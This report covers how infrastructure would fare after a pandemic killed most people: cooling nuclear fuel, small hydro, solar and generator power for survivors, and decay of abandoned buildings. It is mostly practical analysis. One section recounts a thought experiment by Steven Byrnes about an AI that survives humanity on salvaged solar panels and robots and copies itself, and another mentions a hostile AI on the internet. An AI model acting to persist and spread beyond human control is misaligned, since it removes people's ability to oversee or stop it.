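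Some newer reactors need less human intervention to stay cool. The AP1000, which operates in China and the United States, has a water tank above its containment building. Gravity feeds the water down the outside of the steel containment, and air carries the heat away. This can cool the reactor for 72 hours without operators, pumps or generators, after which somebody has to refill the tank. NuScale, a US company, has designed a small reactor that sits in a large pool and should cool indefinitely without intervention, but none is in service.

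After spent fuel has cooled in a pool for some years, workers can seal it in a dry cask, a steel canister inside a concrete shell. These casks are already widespread, and they need neither water nor electricity for cooling because air enters through vents at the bottom, warms up, and leaves at the top. Debris could block the vents, and the steel will eventually corrode. The NRC's long-term analysis assumes somebody replaces the casks about once a century. For the first generation of survivors, fuel in dry casks is a much smaller danger than fuel in pools.

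### What loss of cooling did at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The station's three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Yoshida's *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* describes decay heat as a central problem in bringing the station under control.

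Unit 1 lost its batteries as well, and its fuel began to melt within about five hours. Steam-driven pumps kept water flowing for about a day and a half at Unit 3 and almost three days at Unit 2, but the fuel in both reactors then melted too. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdown because one air-cooled generator survived the flood, and workers shared its power between them.

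The fuel in the pools did not burn. The greatest worry was the pool at Unit 4, which held a whole core that workers had removed a few months earlier. Water leaking in from a neighbouring compartment helped keep the fuel covered, and crews later added more with a concrete pump truck. The fuel in nine dry casks stayed intact even though the tsunami flooded the building that held them.

Wind carried most of the radioactive material over the Pacific. On 15 March it blew inland, and rain and snow deposited caesium in a strip extending about 40 kilometres north-west, beyond the 20-kilometre evacuation zone. Evacuation orders later covered about 1,150 square kilometres. United Nations scientists have found no health effects among residents that they can attribute directly to radiation, but local authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the strain of evacuation.

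An accident at an unattended station could be worse than the one at Fukushima, where workers pumped seawater into the reactors with fire engines and refilled the pools. Without them, more of the fuel could have melted or burned. But a pandemic would not flood the generators, as the tsunami did at Fukushima, so the fuel would have about a week to cool before the diesel ran out.

### Zaporizhzhia on backup power

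Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear station, shows how long a crew can keep fuel safe under bad conditions. Russian forces captured it in March 2022. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reported that the station had ten outside power lines before the war and depended on one by August 2026. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, meaning their cooling water is too cool to boil at normal air pressure.

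The longest outage began on 23 September 2025, when fighting damaged the last working line. UN News' *Ukraine* (2025) reports that a week later the station had eight diesel generators running, nine on standby and three under maintenance. Staff rotated the running generators so that they could service the others. The station had fuel for more than ten days, spare parts for the power line and people who could repair it, but the fighting kept them away from the line. The station regained outside power after 30 days, once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had negotiated a local ceasefire, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*.

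Another outage lasted 18 days in August and September 2026. On the evening external power returned, the station was drawing only 11 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). That would supply about 7,000 people at today's US rate of use. A small hydro plant could provide it if survivors could connect the plant to the station.

The Zaporizhzhia station lost all outside power for the 28th time on 25 November 2026. Staff switched off the heating on site and two of the four generators that had started. They also stopped every pump that removes heat from the reactors and all the pool pumps except those at Units 1 and 6, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Temperatures rose slowly, so staff had to restart pumps only occasionally. Power returned on 5 December,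 after eleven days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

Such economies work because the fuel has had years to cool. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, estimates in *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) that even a total loss of power would take about three weeks to cause an accident. Greenpeace estimates at least two weeks, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Record blackout at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025). Neither estimate applies to a reactor that has only recently shut down. Nuclear Engineering International reported in August 2026 that staff at Zaporizhzhia had also raised the water level in all six pools to gain more time before the water boils.

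The station had 159 licensed reactor operators before the invasion and now has 22, according to the Kyiv Independent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers staffing adequate for reactors in cold shutdown. The Ukrainian Nuclear Society, which represents more than 3,500 specialists, replied that he understates the danger, the Kyiv Independent reported. The reactors have stayed cool so far, which supports Grossi on routine cooling but is weaker evidence that the staff could handle an emergency at several units at once, when experienced operators would matter most.

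Survivors would have far fewer people than even the reduced workforce at Zaporizhzhia, which the IAEA put at about 5,000 in one update, with 800 vacancies. Crews there also received diesel from elsewhere and could call on outside repair teams. Zaporizhzhia therefore gives some idea of what survivors would need to keep fuel cool, but little reason to expect a station to stay safe unattended.

### Bringing a reactor back

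Owners are trying to reopen three US stations that closed largely because their electricity seemed too expensive, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The stations are Duane Arnold in Iowa, Palisades in Michigan and Crane in Pennsylvania. Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted in 1979. The table compares Palisades and Crane.

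| | Palisades | Crane |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | May 2022 | September 2019 |
| Time shut by December 2026 | 4½ years | About 7 years |
| Electrical output | 805 MW | About 835 MW |
| Money | $1.5 billion federal loan, plus state funding | About $1.6 billion planned |
| Staff | About 220 after closure, more than 600 for the restart | About 600 planned |
| Main repairs | Cracked steam-generator tubes | New main transformer; work on turbine, generator, cooling and controls |
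| Status in late 2026 | Fuel loaded, in cold shutdown | Restart due in 2027 |

No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began, according to the Associated Press. To restart a closed reactor, its owners have to rehire and retrain workers, check the equipment, find fuel and regain a licence.

Survivors could ignore the licence, but some of the faults at Palisades would also keep them from restarting the reactor. Inspectors found signs of cracking in more than 1,100 of the roughly 16,000 thin tubes in its steam generators. These tubes separate the reactor's radioactive water from the clean water that drives the turbine, and a burst tube would let the two mix. Operators normally fill idle steam generators with treated water to limit corrosion. Critics of the restart say nobody did this at Palisades after it closed, and survivors would be even less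 likely to do it during a pandemic.

Small mishaps can also require a large industry to fix. In September 2026 a fuel assembly at Palisades tilted after the loading machine released it. Within two weeks, engineers designed, built and delivered a special machine to retrieve it (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). In October the US energy secretary said the reactor might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026), but on 30 November the owner still had to finish testing, heat the cooling system and start the chain reaction.

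Crane has been shut for longer. The NRC has completed its environmental review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, federal officials expected the station to generate electricity by mid-2027. Both projects can order parts, hire specialists and draw power from a working grid, so their progress is close to the best that survivors could hope for at a station that has stood idle for years.

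A surviving crew that had kept the cooling going might be able to restart a reactor that stopped only a week earlier. The fuel would still be in place, the equipment would have been working recently, and in normal times operators often restart reactors within days of an automatic shutdown. The crew would first need roughly 20 MW from another plant to run the main coolant pumps, then a grid large enough to take the reactor's output. An 805 MW reactor would supply about 14% of the power Portugal was using when its grid failed in 2025, so an automatic shutdown could bring down a grid of that size.

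A group of 1,000 people could not restart a nuclear power station, and a group of 100,000 almost certainly couldn't either. Only a group of 10 million could realistically attempt it. The Zaporizhzhia plant has thousands of staff but still cannot restart until it has secure cooling water and outside power, according to the IAEA's *Update 297* (2025).

Smaller groups could salvage parts instead. The diesel generators, transformers, cables and workshop tools would be especially useful to a town. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the turbine hall is normally free of significant contamination. But taking the generators too early would remove the cooling system's backup power. It is safest to keep the fuel cool for as long as possible and strip the station later.

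### Would meltdowns threaten everyone?

Rodriguez expects power plant meltdowns and nuclear fallout to raise the death toll in the years after a collapse. She does not expect the radiation to kill everyone, or to reduce fertility or life expectancy enough to threaten extinction.

A rough calculation supports her. The world has about 440 reactors at roughly 180 sites. If every site contaminated as much land as Fukushima's evacuation orders covered, the total would be about 207,000 square kilometres, or 0.14% of the world's land.

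Pool fires could make this much worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Can the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Avoid a Major Disaster?* warns that meltdowns or pool fires at the plant could release as much radiation as Fukushima, or even Chernobyl. The NRC has estimated that a severe fire in one densely packed US pool could force people to leave roughly 30,000 square kilometres. If that happened at all 180 sites, the affected area would be 5.4 million square kilometres, or 3.6% of the world's land. The total could be higher because some sites have several pools, or lower because many pools hold less fuel, some contamination would fall on the sea, and neighbouring zones would overlap.

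People could also survive in much of that area. Japan ordered evacuation where it expected a dose above 20 millisieverts a year. By the usual rule of thumb, that dose eventually causes about one extra fatal cancer per thousand people for each year of exposure. Survivors short of food or shelter might reasonably accept that risk, although places close to a damaged reactor could be far more dangerous.

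Survivors might not know which places those were. Rostampour reported that by July 2026, more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations around Zaporizhzhia appeared to have stopped transmitting because of damage or power cuts. Survivors would need handheld meters, which they could find at nuclear power stations and in some hospitals and fire stations.

Rodriguez's conclusion is strongest if many groups survive far apart. Only about seven power reactors operate in the Southern Hemisphere, in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. If only a few thousand people survived worldwide, losing one group to radiation could matter much more. Contamination would also hinder salvage more than the share of land affected suggests, because most reactors are in Europe, North America and East Asia, near many of the cities and factories that survivors would want to use.

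## Dams, solar panels and generators as local power

A group of 1,000 survivors could get enough electricity for its most valuable uses from a small dam, a river, solar panels or a standby generator, because those uses need very little power. It could not run a nuclear station, and most coal and gas plants would be far too big for it.

### A power budget for 1,000 people

The table gives a rough daily budget in kilowatt-hours (kWh). It leaves out cooking and heating, for which people could burn wood.

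| Use | Assumption | kWh per day |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Lights, vaccine fridge, steriliser, oxygen concentrator | 25 |
| Water pumps | 50 litres per person, raised 50 metres at 50% efficiency | 14 |
| Refrigeration | 50 shared fridges or freezers | 50 |
| Radio | One set averaging 50 watts | 1 |
| Workshop | 10 kilowatts of tools for six hours | 60 |
| Lighting | Two 5-watt bulbs for five hours in each of 250 homes | 13 |
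| Total | | 163 |

This averages 6.8 kilowatts (kW), or about 7 watts per person, which is less than half a percent of what the average American uses today. The supply would also have to meet peaks of perhaps 20 kW, when the tools, pumps and fridges all run at once.

### What keeps a hydro plant running

The power of a hydro plant depends on how much water it has and how far the water falls:

*P* = 9.81 · *Q* · *h* · *η*

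Here *P* is the power in kilowatts, *Q* the flow in cubic metres per second, *h* the drop in metres and *η* the efficiency. A stream that carries 340 litres a second down a 10-metre drop gives 20 kW at 60% efficiency, enough for the whole budget.

Water enters a hydroelectric plant through a screen that keeps out branches, then runs down a pipe to a turbine, which turns the generator. A governor adjusts the flow to keep the turbine's speed steady. The plant needs no fuel deliveries, and companies already run many such plants from distant control rooms, with crews visiting only occasionally.

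Without those visits, debris would probably cause the first trouble. Leaves and branches pile up against the screen and reduce the flow of water, which could cut output within days of an autumn storm. The bearings need clean oil and overheat if it leaks away or dirt clogs the cooling system. The controls shut the turbine down when a bearing gets hot or the power line develops a fault, so a plant could stop long before any major part breaks. To restart it, somebody has to find the cause and reset the controls.

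When a dam's turbine stops, the river water needs another way past the dam. At some dams it flows over an open spillway that nobody has to operate. Others have spillway gates that someone must raise, usually with electric motors, and if the gates stay shut during a flood, water may pour over the top of the dam. A concrete dam can often withstand this, but flowing water quickly cuts through an earth dam. A small group would do best to choose a small plant with an open spillway and have somebody clear debris from the intake screen every day.

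### When dam maintenance stops

Mosul Dam on the Tigris, the largest in Iraq, is an extreme example of a dam that needs constant work, because it stands on layers of gypsum, which dissolves in water. Practical Engineering's *Fixing the Most Dangerous Dam in the World* explains that its designers decided on a grout curtain. Workers drill holes from a tunnel under the dam and fill the cavities with grout, a mixture of cement, clay and water. The government finished the dam before the curtain was complete, and the gypsum has kept dissolving. In the U.S. Army's *Mosul Dam Task Force celebrates mission completion* (2019), the officer in charge of the American team calls it "a construction project that never ends". Iraqi crews had placed 126,000 cubic metres of grout since 1991, or about 13 cubic metres (two lorryloads) a day.

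The grouting stopped in 2014, when ISIS fighters overran the dam. They soon lost it, but they had looted supplies and damaged equipment, so the returning crews could not work properly. The rescue that began in 2016 would have been far beyond a small group of survivors. *Mosul Dam* (Vargas, Sawitzki and colleagues, 2020) reports that it needed about 1,000 people on site, who drilled day and night, six days a week. By 2019 they had pumped in another 40,000 cubic metres of grout and trained 250 Iraqi staff to carry on.

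Even so, the dam survived the interruption. The provincial governor called its condition good in Shafaq News' *Mosul Dam holding strong despite Iraq's worsening water crisis* (2025). Iraq's main dams, including Mosul, were 70 to 80% full in July 2026, according to Peregraf's *Iraq's Main Dams 70–80% Full* (2026). The water ministry has sought consultants to design a permanent solution, according to 964media's *Ministry dismisses reports on Badoosh Dam removal*.

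Survivors who could not maintain a dam could make it safer by lowering the water behind it. Trevi, the Italian contractor at Mosul, writes that the gypsum under the dam dissolved markedly faster when the reservoir stood above 318 metres, so engineers advised keeping it below that level, although this meant less electricity and irrigation water. But survivors would need working outlets near the base of the dam to lower the reservoir, and at Mosul those also needed repair.

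The two dams that failed above the Libyan city of Derna are a more typical warning, since most dams do not stand on gypsum. A Yugoslav company built them of earth and rock in the 1970s to control floods. Inspectors found cracks in 1998, but a Turkish company began repairs only in 2010. It left within months, when the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi started, and nobody finished the work. On the night of 10 September 2023, Storm Daniel filled the normally dry valley, both dams collapsed, and the flood killed thousands of people.

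Neglect may not fully explain the collapse, because the rain was exceptional and some engineers suspect that the spillways were too small even for dams in good repair. But the dams had stood for twelve years after the repair crew left, so an earth dam that has held for a decade without repairs may still fail in the next big storm. Survivors would be safer living outside the valley below it.

### The river generators of Goražde

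People can also take power from a river without a dam. Serb forces besieged the Bosnian town of Goražde during the war of 1992–95 and cut off its electricity, while refugees nearly doubled its population to 70,000. Niksic describes in *Bosnian war survivors share survival tips with Ukraine* how a few mechanical engineers and electricians from the town's factories built a floating generator. It was a paddlewheel on a wooden platform, with barrels to keep it afloat and ropes to hold it near a bridge over the Drina. A cable carried the electricity up to the bridge, and thinner cables ran from there to nearby buildings.

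The Sarajevo Times credits the invention to a car mechanic, Juso Velić, who built it from car parts, a washing machine and four barrels. It rocked from side to side when he first put it in the river, so he added two more barrels. It then produced 400 volts. People built more than 300 others, using engines, alternators and condensers from wrecked cars, homes and bombed factories. Condensers, now usually called capacitors, let an ordinary electric motor work as a generator, which may be why a washing machine was useful.

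A similar design gives an upper limit on the power the Goražde machines supplied, which can't be calculated from their voltage alone. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, a Belgian company tested floating paddlewheels in a current of 2.5 metres per second, and they produced 3.5, 7 and 11 kW, depending on the length of the wheel. If 300 machines in Goražde had each produced 3.5 kW, they would have supplied about 1 megawatt, or 15 watts per person. The real figure was probably much lower, since the builders were using scrap and some machines would have been out of order at any time.

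People remember the generators supplying Gorazde's hospital, while households near the river could keep one bulb lit, listen to the radio and sometimes watch television. The generators also powered drills and other machines, according to N1's *Gorazde residents hope their wartime invention will help Ukrainians*. Gonçalves (2020) saw them still turning when a United Nations observer team came in October 1995, and recalls in *“The need sharpens the ingenuity” (Gorazde 1992/95)* that they gave little power but enough for the town's most basic needs.

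Crews went out at night to avoid gunfire, and some of them died. Around one New Year, the Drina rose suddenly and destroyed or swept away more than half the machines. Survivors of a pandemic would not be under fire, but they would need a way to pull their wheels ashore before a flood. They would also need a fast river, because the power of a current rises with the cube of its speed. When the current at the Belgian test site fell to its minimum of 1.94 metres per second, a wheel would have lost more than half its output.

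The builders in Goražde made no drawings and did their calculations in their heads. Armstrong (2023), in *Bosnians use their experience of the war in the Balkans*, reports that Bosnians were sharing what they had learned with Ukrainians, whose power grid was under attack. The town had dismantled its machines after the war, so the regional governor had to appeal on the radio for surviving documents and memories. Two of the original team were still alive to help.

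In besieged Sarajevo, engineers restarted a small power plant from 1917 that was already a museum piece. It produced about 160 kW. Its director recalled in the FAMA Collection's *Functioning of the Electrical System* that this was enough for one hospital's essential needs. It is also more than 20 times the budget for 1,000 people. Museums might be a good place for survivors to start looking for machinery they can understand and repair.

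### Solar panels without a grid

Solar panels need no fuel and have no moving parts. They produce direct current, so most systems need an inverter to convert it to the alternating current that household equipment uses. Most also need batteries to supply power at night. The lifetimes for panels and inverters in the table come from Richards, and the other figures are typical values.

| Part | Typical life | Loss per year |
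|---|---|---|
| Panel | 25–30 years | About 0.5% of output |
| Inverter | 10–15 years | Little, until it fails |
| Lithium battery | 10–15 years | 2–3% of capacity |
| Lead-acid battery | 3–10 years | Varies; fastest if left flat |

A panel whose output falls by 0.5% a year still produces 86% of its original output after 30 years and 78% after 50. Some panels will fail earlier because the glass breaks or water gets in, but many should outlast their official lifetime. Cheap solar devices can fail much sooner. Some people in Sarajevo had solar lamps during the siege, but these held little charge and soon broke down, according to the FAMA Collection's *Elektroprivreda Building*.

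If each kilowatt of panels yields 2 kWh on a winter day, 1,000 people would need about 82 kW of them, or roughly 200 modern panels. They would also need about 206 kWh of storage to get through two dark days with the workshop closed. Four electric car battery packs could hold that much. It would take nearly 700 ordinary car batteries if people used only about half the charge in each to keep them from wearing out quickly.

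Most solar panels on houses today would stop supplying power as soon as the grid failed, even in bright sunshine. Their inverters work only by sensing the grid's voltage and feeding in current in step with it. Safety rules also require them to switch off when the grid goes down, usually within two seconds, because they could otherwise electrify a line that a repair crew believes is dead.

A skilled electrician can make the panels work without the public grid by connecting them to a charge controller and batteries and adding an off-grid inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency. Alternatively, the electrician can keep the existing inverters and use a generator or a battery inverter to create a small grid for them to synchronise with. That arrangement needs some way to reduce the panels' output when the batteries are full. In both cases, the electrician has to disconnect the building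 from the public grid.

This work can be deadly, because panels wired in series can produce hundreds of volts whenever the sun shines, and a direct-current spark doesn't go out as easily as an alternating-current one. Many newer American roofs also have safety devices that cut the panels' output when the inverter stops, which an electrician would have to bypass. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, so a random group of 1,000 American survivors would include two or three on average, though about one group in eleven would have none. A group without an electrician could at least connect a suitable direct-current pump to a panel or two and fill a water tank by day.

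### Could an AI live on salvaged panels?

In an online discussion about whether an AI could outlive humanity, one commenter argued that robots and solar equipment would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Byrnes pointed out that solar cells can work for 30 years and asked what exactly would break in weeks or months.

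The commenter answered that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would lose power within two weeks. Byrnes replied that he had chosen solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. He acknowledged that the panels on houses near him shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could fix this with the electronics already attached, some car batteries and wires. The commenter then agreed that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

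Byrnes was right that both human survivors and an AI could still have electricity after the grid failed, but the car batteries he mentioned would not last long. The commenter also expected the first dangerous AIs to need much more computing power than Byrnes assumed, which would make salvaged panels less useful to them. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors can draw about 10 kW, more than the average for 1,000 people in the budget above.

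### Inverters that stopped in 2024

A software lock, such as a remote command or a failed licence check, can also stop some inverters. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in several countries and displayed a message that their use there was not allowed. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* blames a dispute over sales rights and concludes that Deye switched them off over the internet. A reader in Costa Rica commented that he had spent 16 days without power or running water before Deye gave him a code to restart his inverter.

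Anonymous sources told Reuters that someone had disabled the inverters from China, Utility Dive reported in 2025. Deye denies this. It says in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters were affected and that they showed the message automatically after failing a built-in authorisation check.

In both accounts, software disabled working hardware, but whether it was a remote command or a built-in check would matter after a catastrophe. Nobody could send a command to an inverter once the internet was down, but a built-in check might still shut it off, perhaps because it could no longer reach the manufacturer. BornCity interprets a company statement to mean that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working, but nobody seems to have tested this. Survivors would be wise to disconnect their inverters from the internet early, especially if a hostile AI might still be using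 the internet.

### Standby generators and microgrids

A diesel or gas generator is much easier to start than a dead grid, but it wears out quickly. Richards estimates that the United States has about 4 million standby generators, which would be more than one per person if 1% of Americans survived. Each lasts 10,000 to 30,000 running hours, which is 1.1 to 3.4 years of continuous use or 7 to 20 years at four hours a day. A diesel engine is also better suited to short periods at high power than to running all day with almost nothing connected, so a group could charge batteries with its generator and then switch it off.

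US diesel stocks would run all these generators at full power for about nine days. The stock is 4.5 billion gallons, and a gallon yields about 13.5 kWh, for a total of about 61 billion kWh. Richards calculates that the diesel would last less than a day, but only by inverting the rate and assuming that a generator burns 13.5 gallons to produce 1 kWh. Richards's estimate for natural gas should be 19 to 42 days instead of 23 to 51, because it was calculated by dividing a stock in cubic metres by a rate of use in kilograms.

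These totals still overstate how scarce fuel would be after depopulation. A group of 1,000 that met its whole budget with diesel would burn about 12 gallons a day, or 4,400 a year, roughly half a large road tanker's load. If 1% of Americans survived, all in such groups, the national stock would in theory last 300 years, but it would spoil long before they could use it all.

Some places already have the equipment for island operation. Richards counts 769 such systems, called microgrids, in the United States. About 42% serve businesses, 14% towns or communities, 11% colleges, 9% healthcare sites and 7% the military. Of the 130 with solar panels, 128 also have some storage. Richards' figures work out to an average capacity of about 250 kW per solar microgrid. With ordinary American sunshine, a microgrid of that size would produce perhaps 50 kW on average, enough for about 7,000 people on the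 budget above.

A microgrid would save survivors much of the electrical work, but they would still depend on its control software and batteries. They would probably also have to move to reach one, because the United States has only one for every 440,000 people.

### Keeping the lights on for decades

Rodriguez writes, in a draft she warns is probably wrong in places, that surviving infrastructure would only just be starting to decay after 100 years. This could be true of a well-built concrete dam, but not of the equipment needed to use its water. Inverters and batteries are likely to fail within a generation. Spares would also age in storage, though more slowly if kept cool and dry.

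A group that relied on solar power would therefore have to use more of its electricity during the day as its batteries wore out. It could pump water and run the workshop around midday, and make ice to keep food cold overnight. Once it ran out of working inverters, it could still use the panels to run direct-current motors and lights. Survivors with a river could also generate power at night, with equipment that is much easier to repair.

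One of the Belgian paddlewheels lit a large public hospital in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Three of the 7 kW version could meet the peak demand of 1,000 people. Somebody had to clear away branches, top up the oil, and replace a chain every 10,000 hours and a generator bearing every 20,000. Running one paddlewheel continuously for 50 years would take about 44 chains and 22 bearings, and survivors might find substitutes in abandoned motorcycles and farm machinery.

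## How empty towns decay, from Pripyat to Fukushima

Generators and batteries last longest in a dry building, and most of what survivors would want to salvage is indoors. Two nuclear accidents show how long buildings stay dry when nobody maintains them, because each emptied whole towns on a known date. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of about 49,000 people near the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in April 1986. Japan cleared the area around Fukushima Daiichi in the spring of 2011.

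### From mould to fallen roofs

Mould spread through evacuated Japanese houses within two summers. In August 2012, the air in a wooden house in Minamisoma that nobody had visited since the evacuation contained more than 52,000 units of live mould per cubic metre. The Japanese standard is 1,000. A house across the street, whose owners came back once a week, had 1,100. That house was only two years old, which may explain some of the difference, but across five houses, mould levels were generally lower where people visited more often. Rats or mice had got into most of the five houses.

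After nearly five years, many houses were no longer fit to live in. The Reconstruction Agency (2016) surveyed 1,341 residents of Iitate, an evacuated village north-west of the power station. About 52% reported damage, mould or mice, and 30.5% said these had made their home unlivable. Boars or monkeys had damaged 34.5% of the houses or gardens. Only 4.3% reported a break-in or theft, and 7.1% reported no damage.

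If 30.5% of homes become unlivable in just under five years, the decay rate is about 7.5% a year, far above BEA's 1.1% for new houses. At 7.5%, if 1% of people survived, the surplus of houses per person would last about 61 years instead of 404. But survivors might accept houses that these owners, who had somewhere else to live, would not. The 2011 earthquake had also damaged some roofs before anyone left. The 7.5% rate is therefore a better guide to how quickly homes stop being ready to move into than to how quickly they decay beyond what people could repair.

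After ten years, the structure of an untouched wooden house in Namie was failing. Qatar Tribune's *A Decade After The Fukushima Disaster Evacuees Still Feel Adrift* describes gaping holes in the ceilings and floor mats caving in. In Tomioka, boars and raccoons were still ruining houses 11 years after the accident, according to The Japan Times (2022). Stars and Stripes' *15 years after Fukushima nuclear disaster, recovery continues in a changed landscape* (2026) reported that plants were growing over abandoned buildings in the zone by year 15.

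Pripyat's buildings are mostly concrete and have lasted longer, though part of School No. 1 collapsed in 2005, 19 years after the town was evacuated. *Roof collapses at Chernobyl nuclear plant* (Tsoukanova, 2013) reports that snow brought down a section of building at the power station in February 2013. The station's own notice, *Inspection of Unit 4 Turbine Hall building constructions is completed*, describes the failure as a partial collapse of the turbine hall's light roof. The roof failed even though the site still had staff.

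Wide, light roofs seem to fail decades before concrete apartment blocks do. Forty years after Pripyat was evacuated, DW found fallen beams blocking the way to the main stage of the town's cinema. Two apartment blocks in the centre still had Soviet emblems on their roofs, and another carried a slogan in huge metal letters.

### Looting, visits and demolition

People did more damage in Pripyat than in Iitate. Looters took radiators, pipes and wiring, and broken windows let in rain and snow. But some buildings were maintained long after 1986. The Jupiter electronics factory closed in 1996, and clean-up workers used the swimming pool until 1998, so the pool has been derelict for 28 years, not 40. Thousands of people still travelled into the zone every day 35 years after the accident, according to Urban Realm. The authorities knocked down and buried the houses in the nearby village of Kopachi,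 so there is nothing left to observe there.

Japan has also removed much of its evidence of decay by demolishing buildings. By October 2024, crews had finished about 88% of the demolitions owners had requested, according to the Ministry of the Environment. *Decision-Making on Building Demolition in Nuclear Accident Evacuation Zones*, by Onuma, Yamanaka and Miyake, found that official schemes and the timing of evacuation orders influenced owners' decisions in Tomioka, so the number of demolished houses is a poor measure of decay.

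Empty houses can hold up much better when someone can get in to air the rooms and fix leaks, as owners could in Musashino City, in western Tokyo. When the city surveyed owners of vacant houses, just under half of those whose house had been empty for ten years or more said it was still livable. The survey had only 43 responses, though, and owners may be optimistic.

### Water, frost, rot, roots and rust

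Most of this damage starts with water. In *The World Without Us*, a 2007 book that imagines everyone vanishing at once, Weisman describes how a typical American wooden house would decay. Rain gets in beside the chimney, where metal strips seal the joint with the roof, and soaks the boards under the shingles. Nails rust and loosen. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute, researchers in Fairbanks also regard water as the main cause of building failure.

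In cold places, frost does the next damage. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so it bursts pipes in unheated houses and widens cracks in walls and roads. The temperature in New York can cross the freezing point up to 40 times in March, and each thaw lets more water into the cracks.

Rot is slower, as fungi digest damp wood and the metal plates that join the roof timbers pull loose. Weisman estimates that the roof of a house will last 50 years, or 100 at most. A farmer in the book says that a hole 18 inches square in the roof is enough to destroy a barn, which Weisman takes to mean within ten years.

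Seeds sprout in the leaves and dust that collect in gutters and cracks. Weisman expects the roots of ailanthus, a fast-growing Chinese tree, to lift New York's pavements and damage its sewers within five years. Survivors could still use the roads then, since a tractor can cross cracks and weeds. Roads would also wear more slowly, because heavy lorries cause most of the wear and few would be running. Survivors would lose a route sooner where a blocked culvert let a stream wash the road away.

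Thick steel lasts longest of these materials, but rust takes up more space than the metal it replaces, so it can force apart bolted plates and jam the gaps that let a bridge expand in summer. A bridge engineer told Weisman that New York's suspension and truss bridges would last two or three centuries without maintenance, while the strongest arch bridges might last 1,000 years. Road salt does the most damage to these bridges today, but nobody would be spreading it after the catastrophe.

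### When concrete stops protecting its steel

Concrete cracks easily when it bends, so builders put steel bars inside it. Fresh concrete is strongly alkaline, which gives the bars a thin film of oxide that prevents rust. Carbon dioxide from the air slowly neutralises the concrete from the surface inwards, a process called carbonation. Once the neutralised layer reaches the bars, they can rust.

The gas has to pass through the concrete it has already neutralised, so it advances more slowly as the layer gets thicker. If the speed is inversely proportional to the depth, the depth grows with the square root of time:

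depth = *k* · √*t*

Here *t* is the age of the concrete in years, and *k* depends on its quality and dampness. Suppose *k* is 4 mm per square root of a year and the bars have 25 mm of concrete over them (the cover). Then √*t* is 25/4, or 6.25, and *t* is about 39 years. The table gives the result for other values.

| Cover over the steel | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 56 years | 14 years | 6 years |
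| 25 mm | 156 years | 39 years | 17 years |
| 40 mm | 400 years | 100 years | 44 years |

Doubling the concrete cover over the steel bars makes their protection last four times as long, so placing the bars a centimetre too close to the surface may have shortened it by decades. The protection period starts when the builders pour the concrete. In the 39-year case, a block that was already 30 years old when most people died would have only about nine years left.

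Even without this protection, the bars need moisture to rust, and concrete inside a heated building is usually too dry. This keeps many old buildings safe even though carbonation has reached their steel, but they would start to deteriorate once the roof leaked. If rust then removed 0.02 mm a year from the surface of a bar 12 mm thick, the bar would be 10 mm thick after 50 years and would have lost 31% of its cross-section. Rust would probably break off pieces of concrete well before that, making the building dangerous to enter while it was still standing.

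### Taps, tunnels and land below sea level

In most cities the taps would run dry within a day or two of the grid failing, because nobody could refill the water towers. Besides power, treatment works need chemicals and people to clean the filters. A group of 10 million could probably keep a large works running, and a group of 100,000 a small one. A thousand people would do better with a well or stream and could boil their drinking water. Rodriguez also suggests leaving water in a clear container in the sun to disinfect it.

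Some cities get their water by gravity. New York's comes mostly downhill from reservoirs to the north, so it could keep flowing without electricity, though it would be untreated. Survivors would have to close valves to the empty districts before winter, or burst pipes there would drain the supply.

Weisman's best-known prediction is about New York's subway. Crews told him they pumped out 13 million gallons of water a day with 753 pumps, and one supervisor thought the whole system could fill within 36 hours if the pumps stopped. In *An Earth Without People*, Weisman told Mirsky only that the city would have a lot of flooding within 48 hours.

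If the pumps stopped, New York's subway would take about nine months to fill with water at the usual rate of inflow. The MTA's *Climate Resilience Roadmap* (2024) puts that rate at 10 million gallons a day, or about 38,000 cubic metres. The subway has roughly 640 kilometres of underground track, which comes to about 10 million cubic metres of space at 16 cubic metres of tunnel per metre of track. After 36 hours, water would fill less than 1% of that space. The lowest tunnels would still flood quickly, since some stations are below the water table, according to CBS News.

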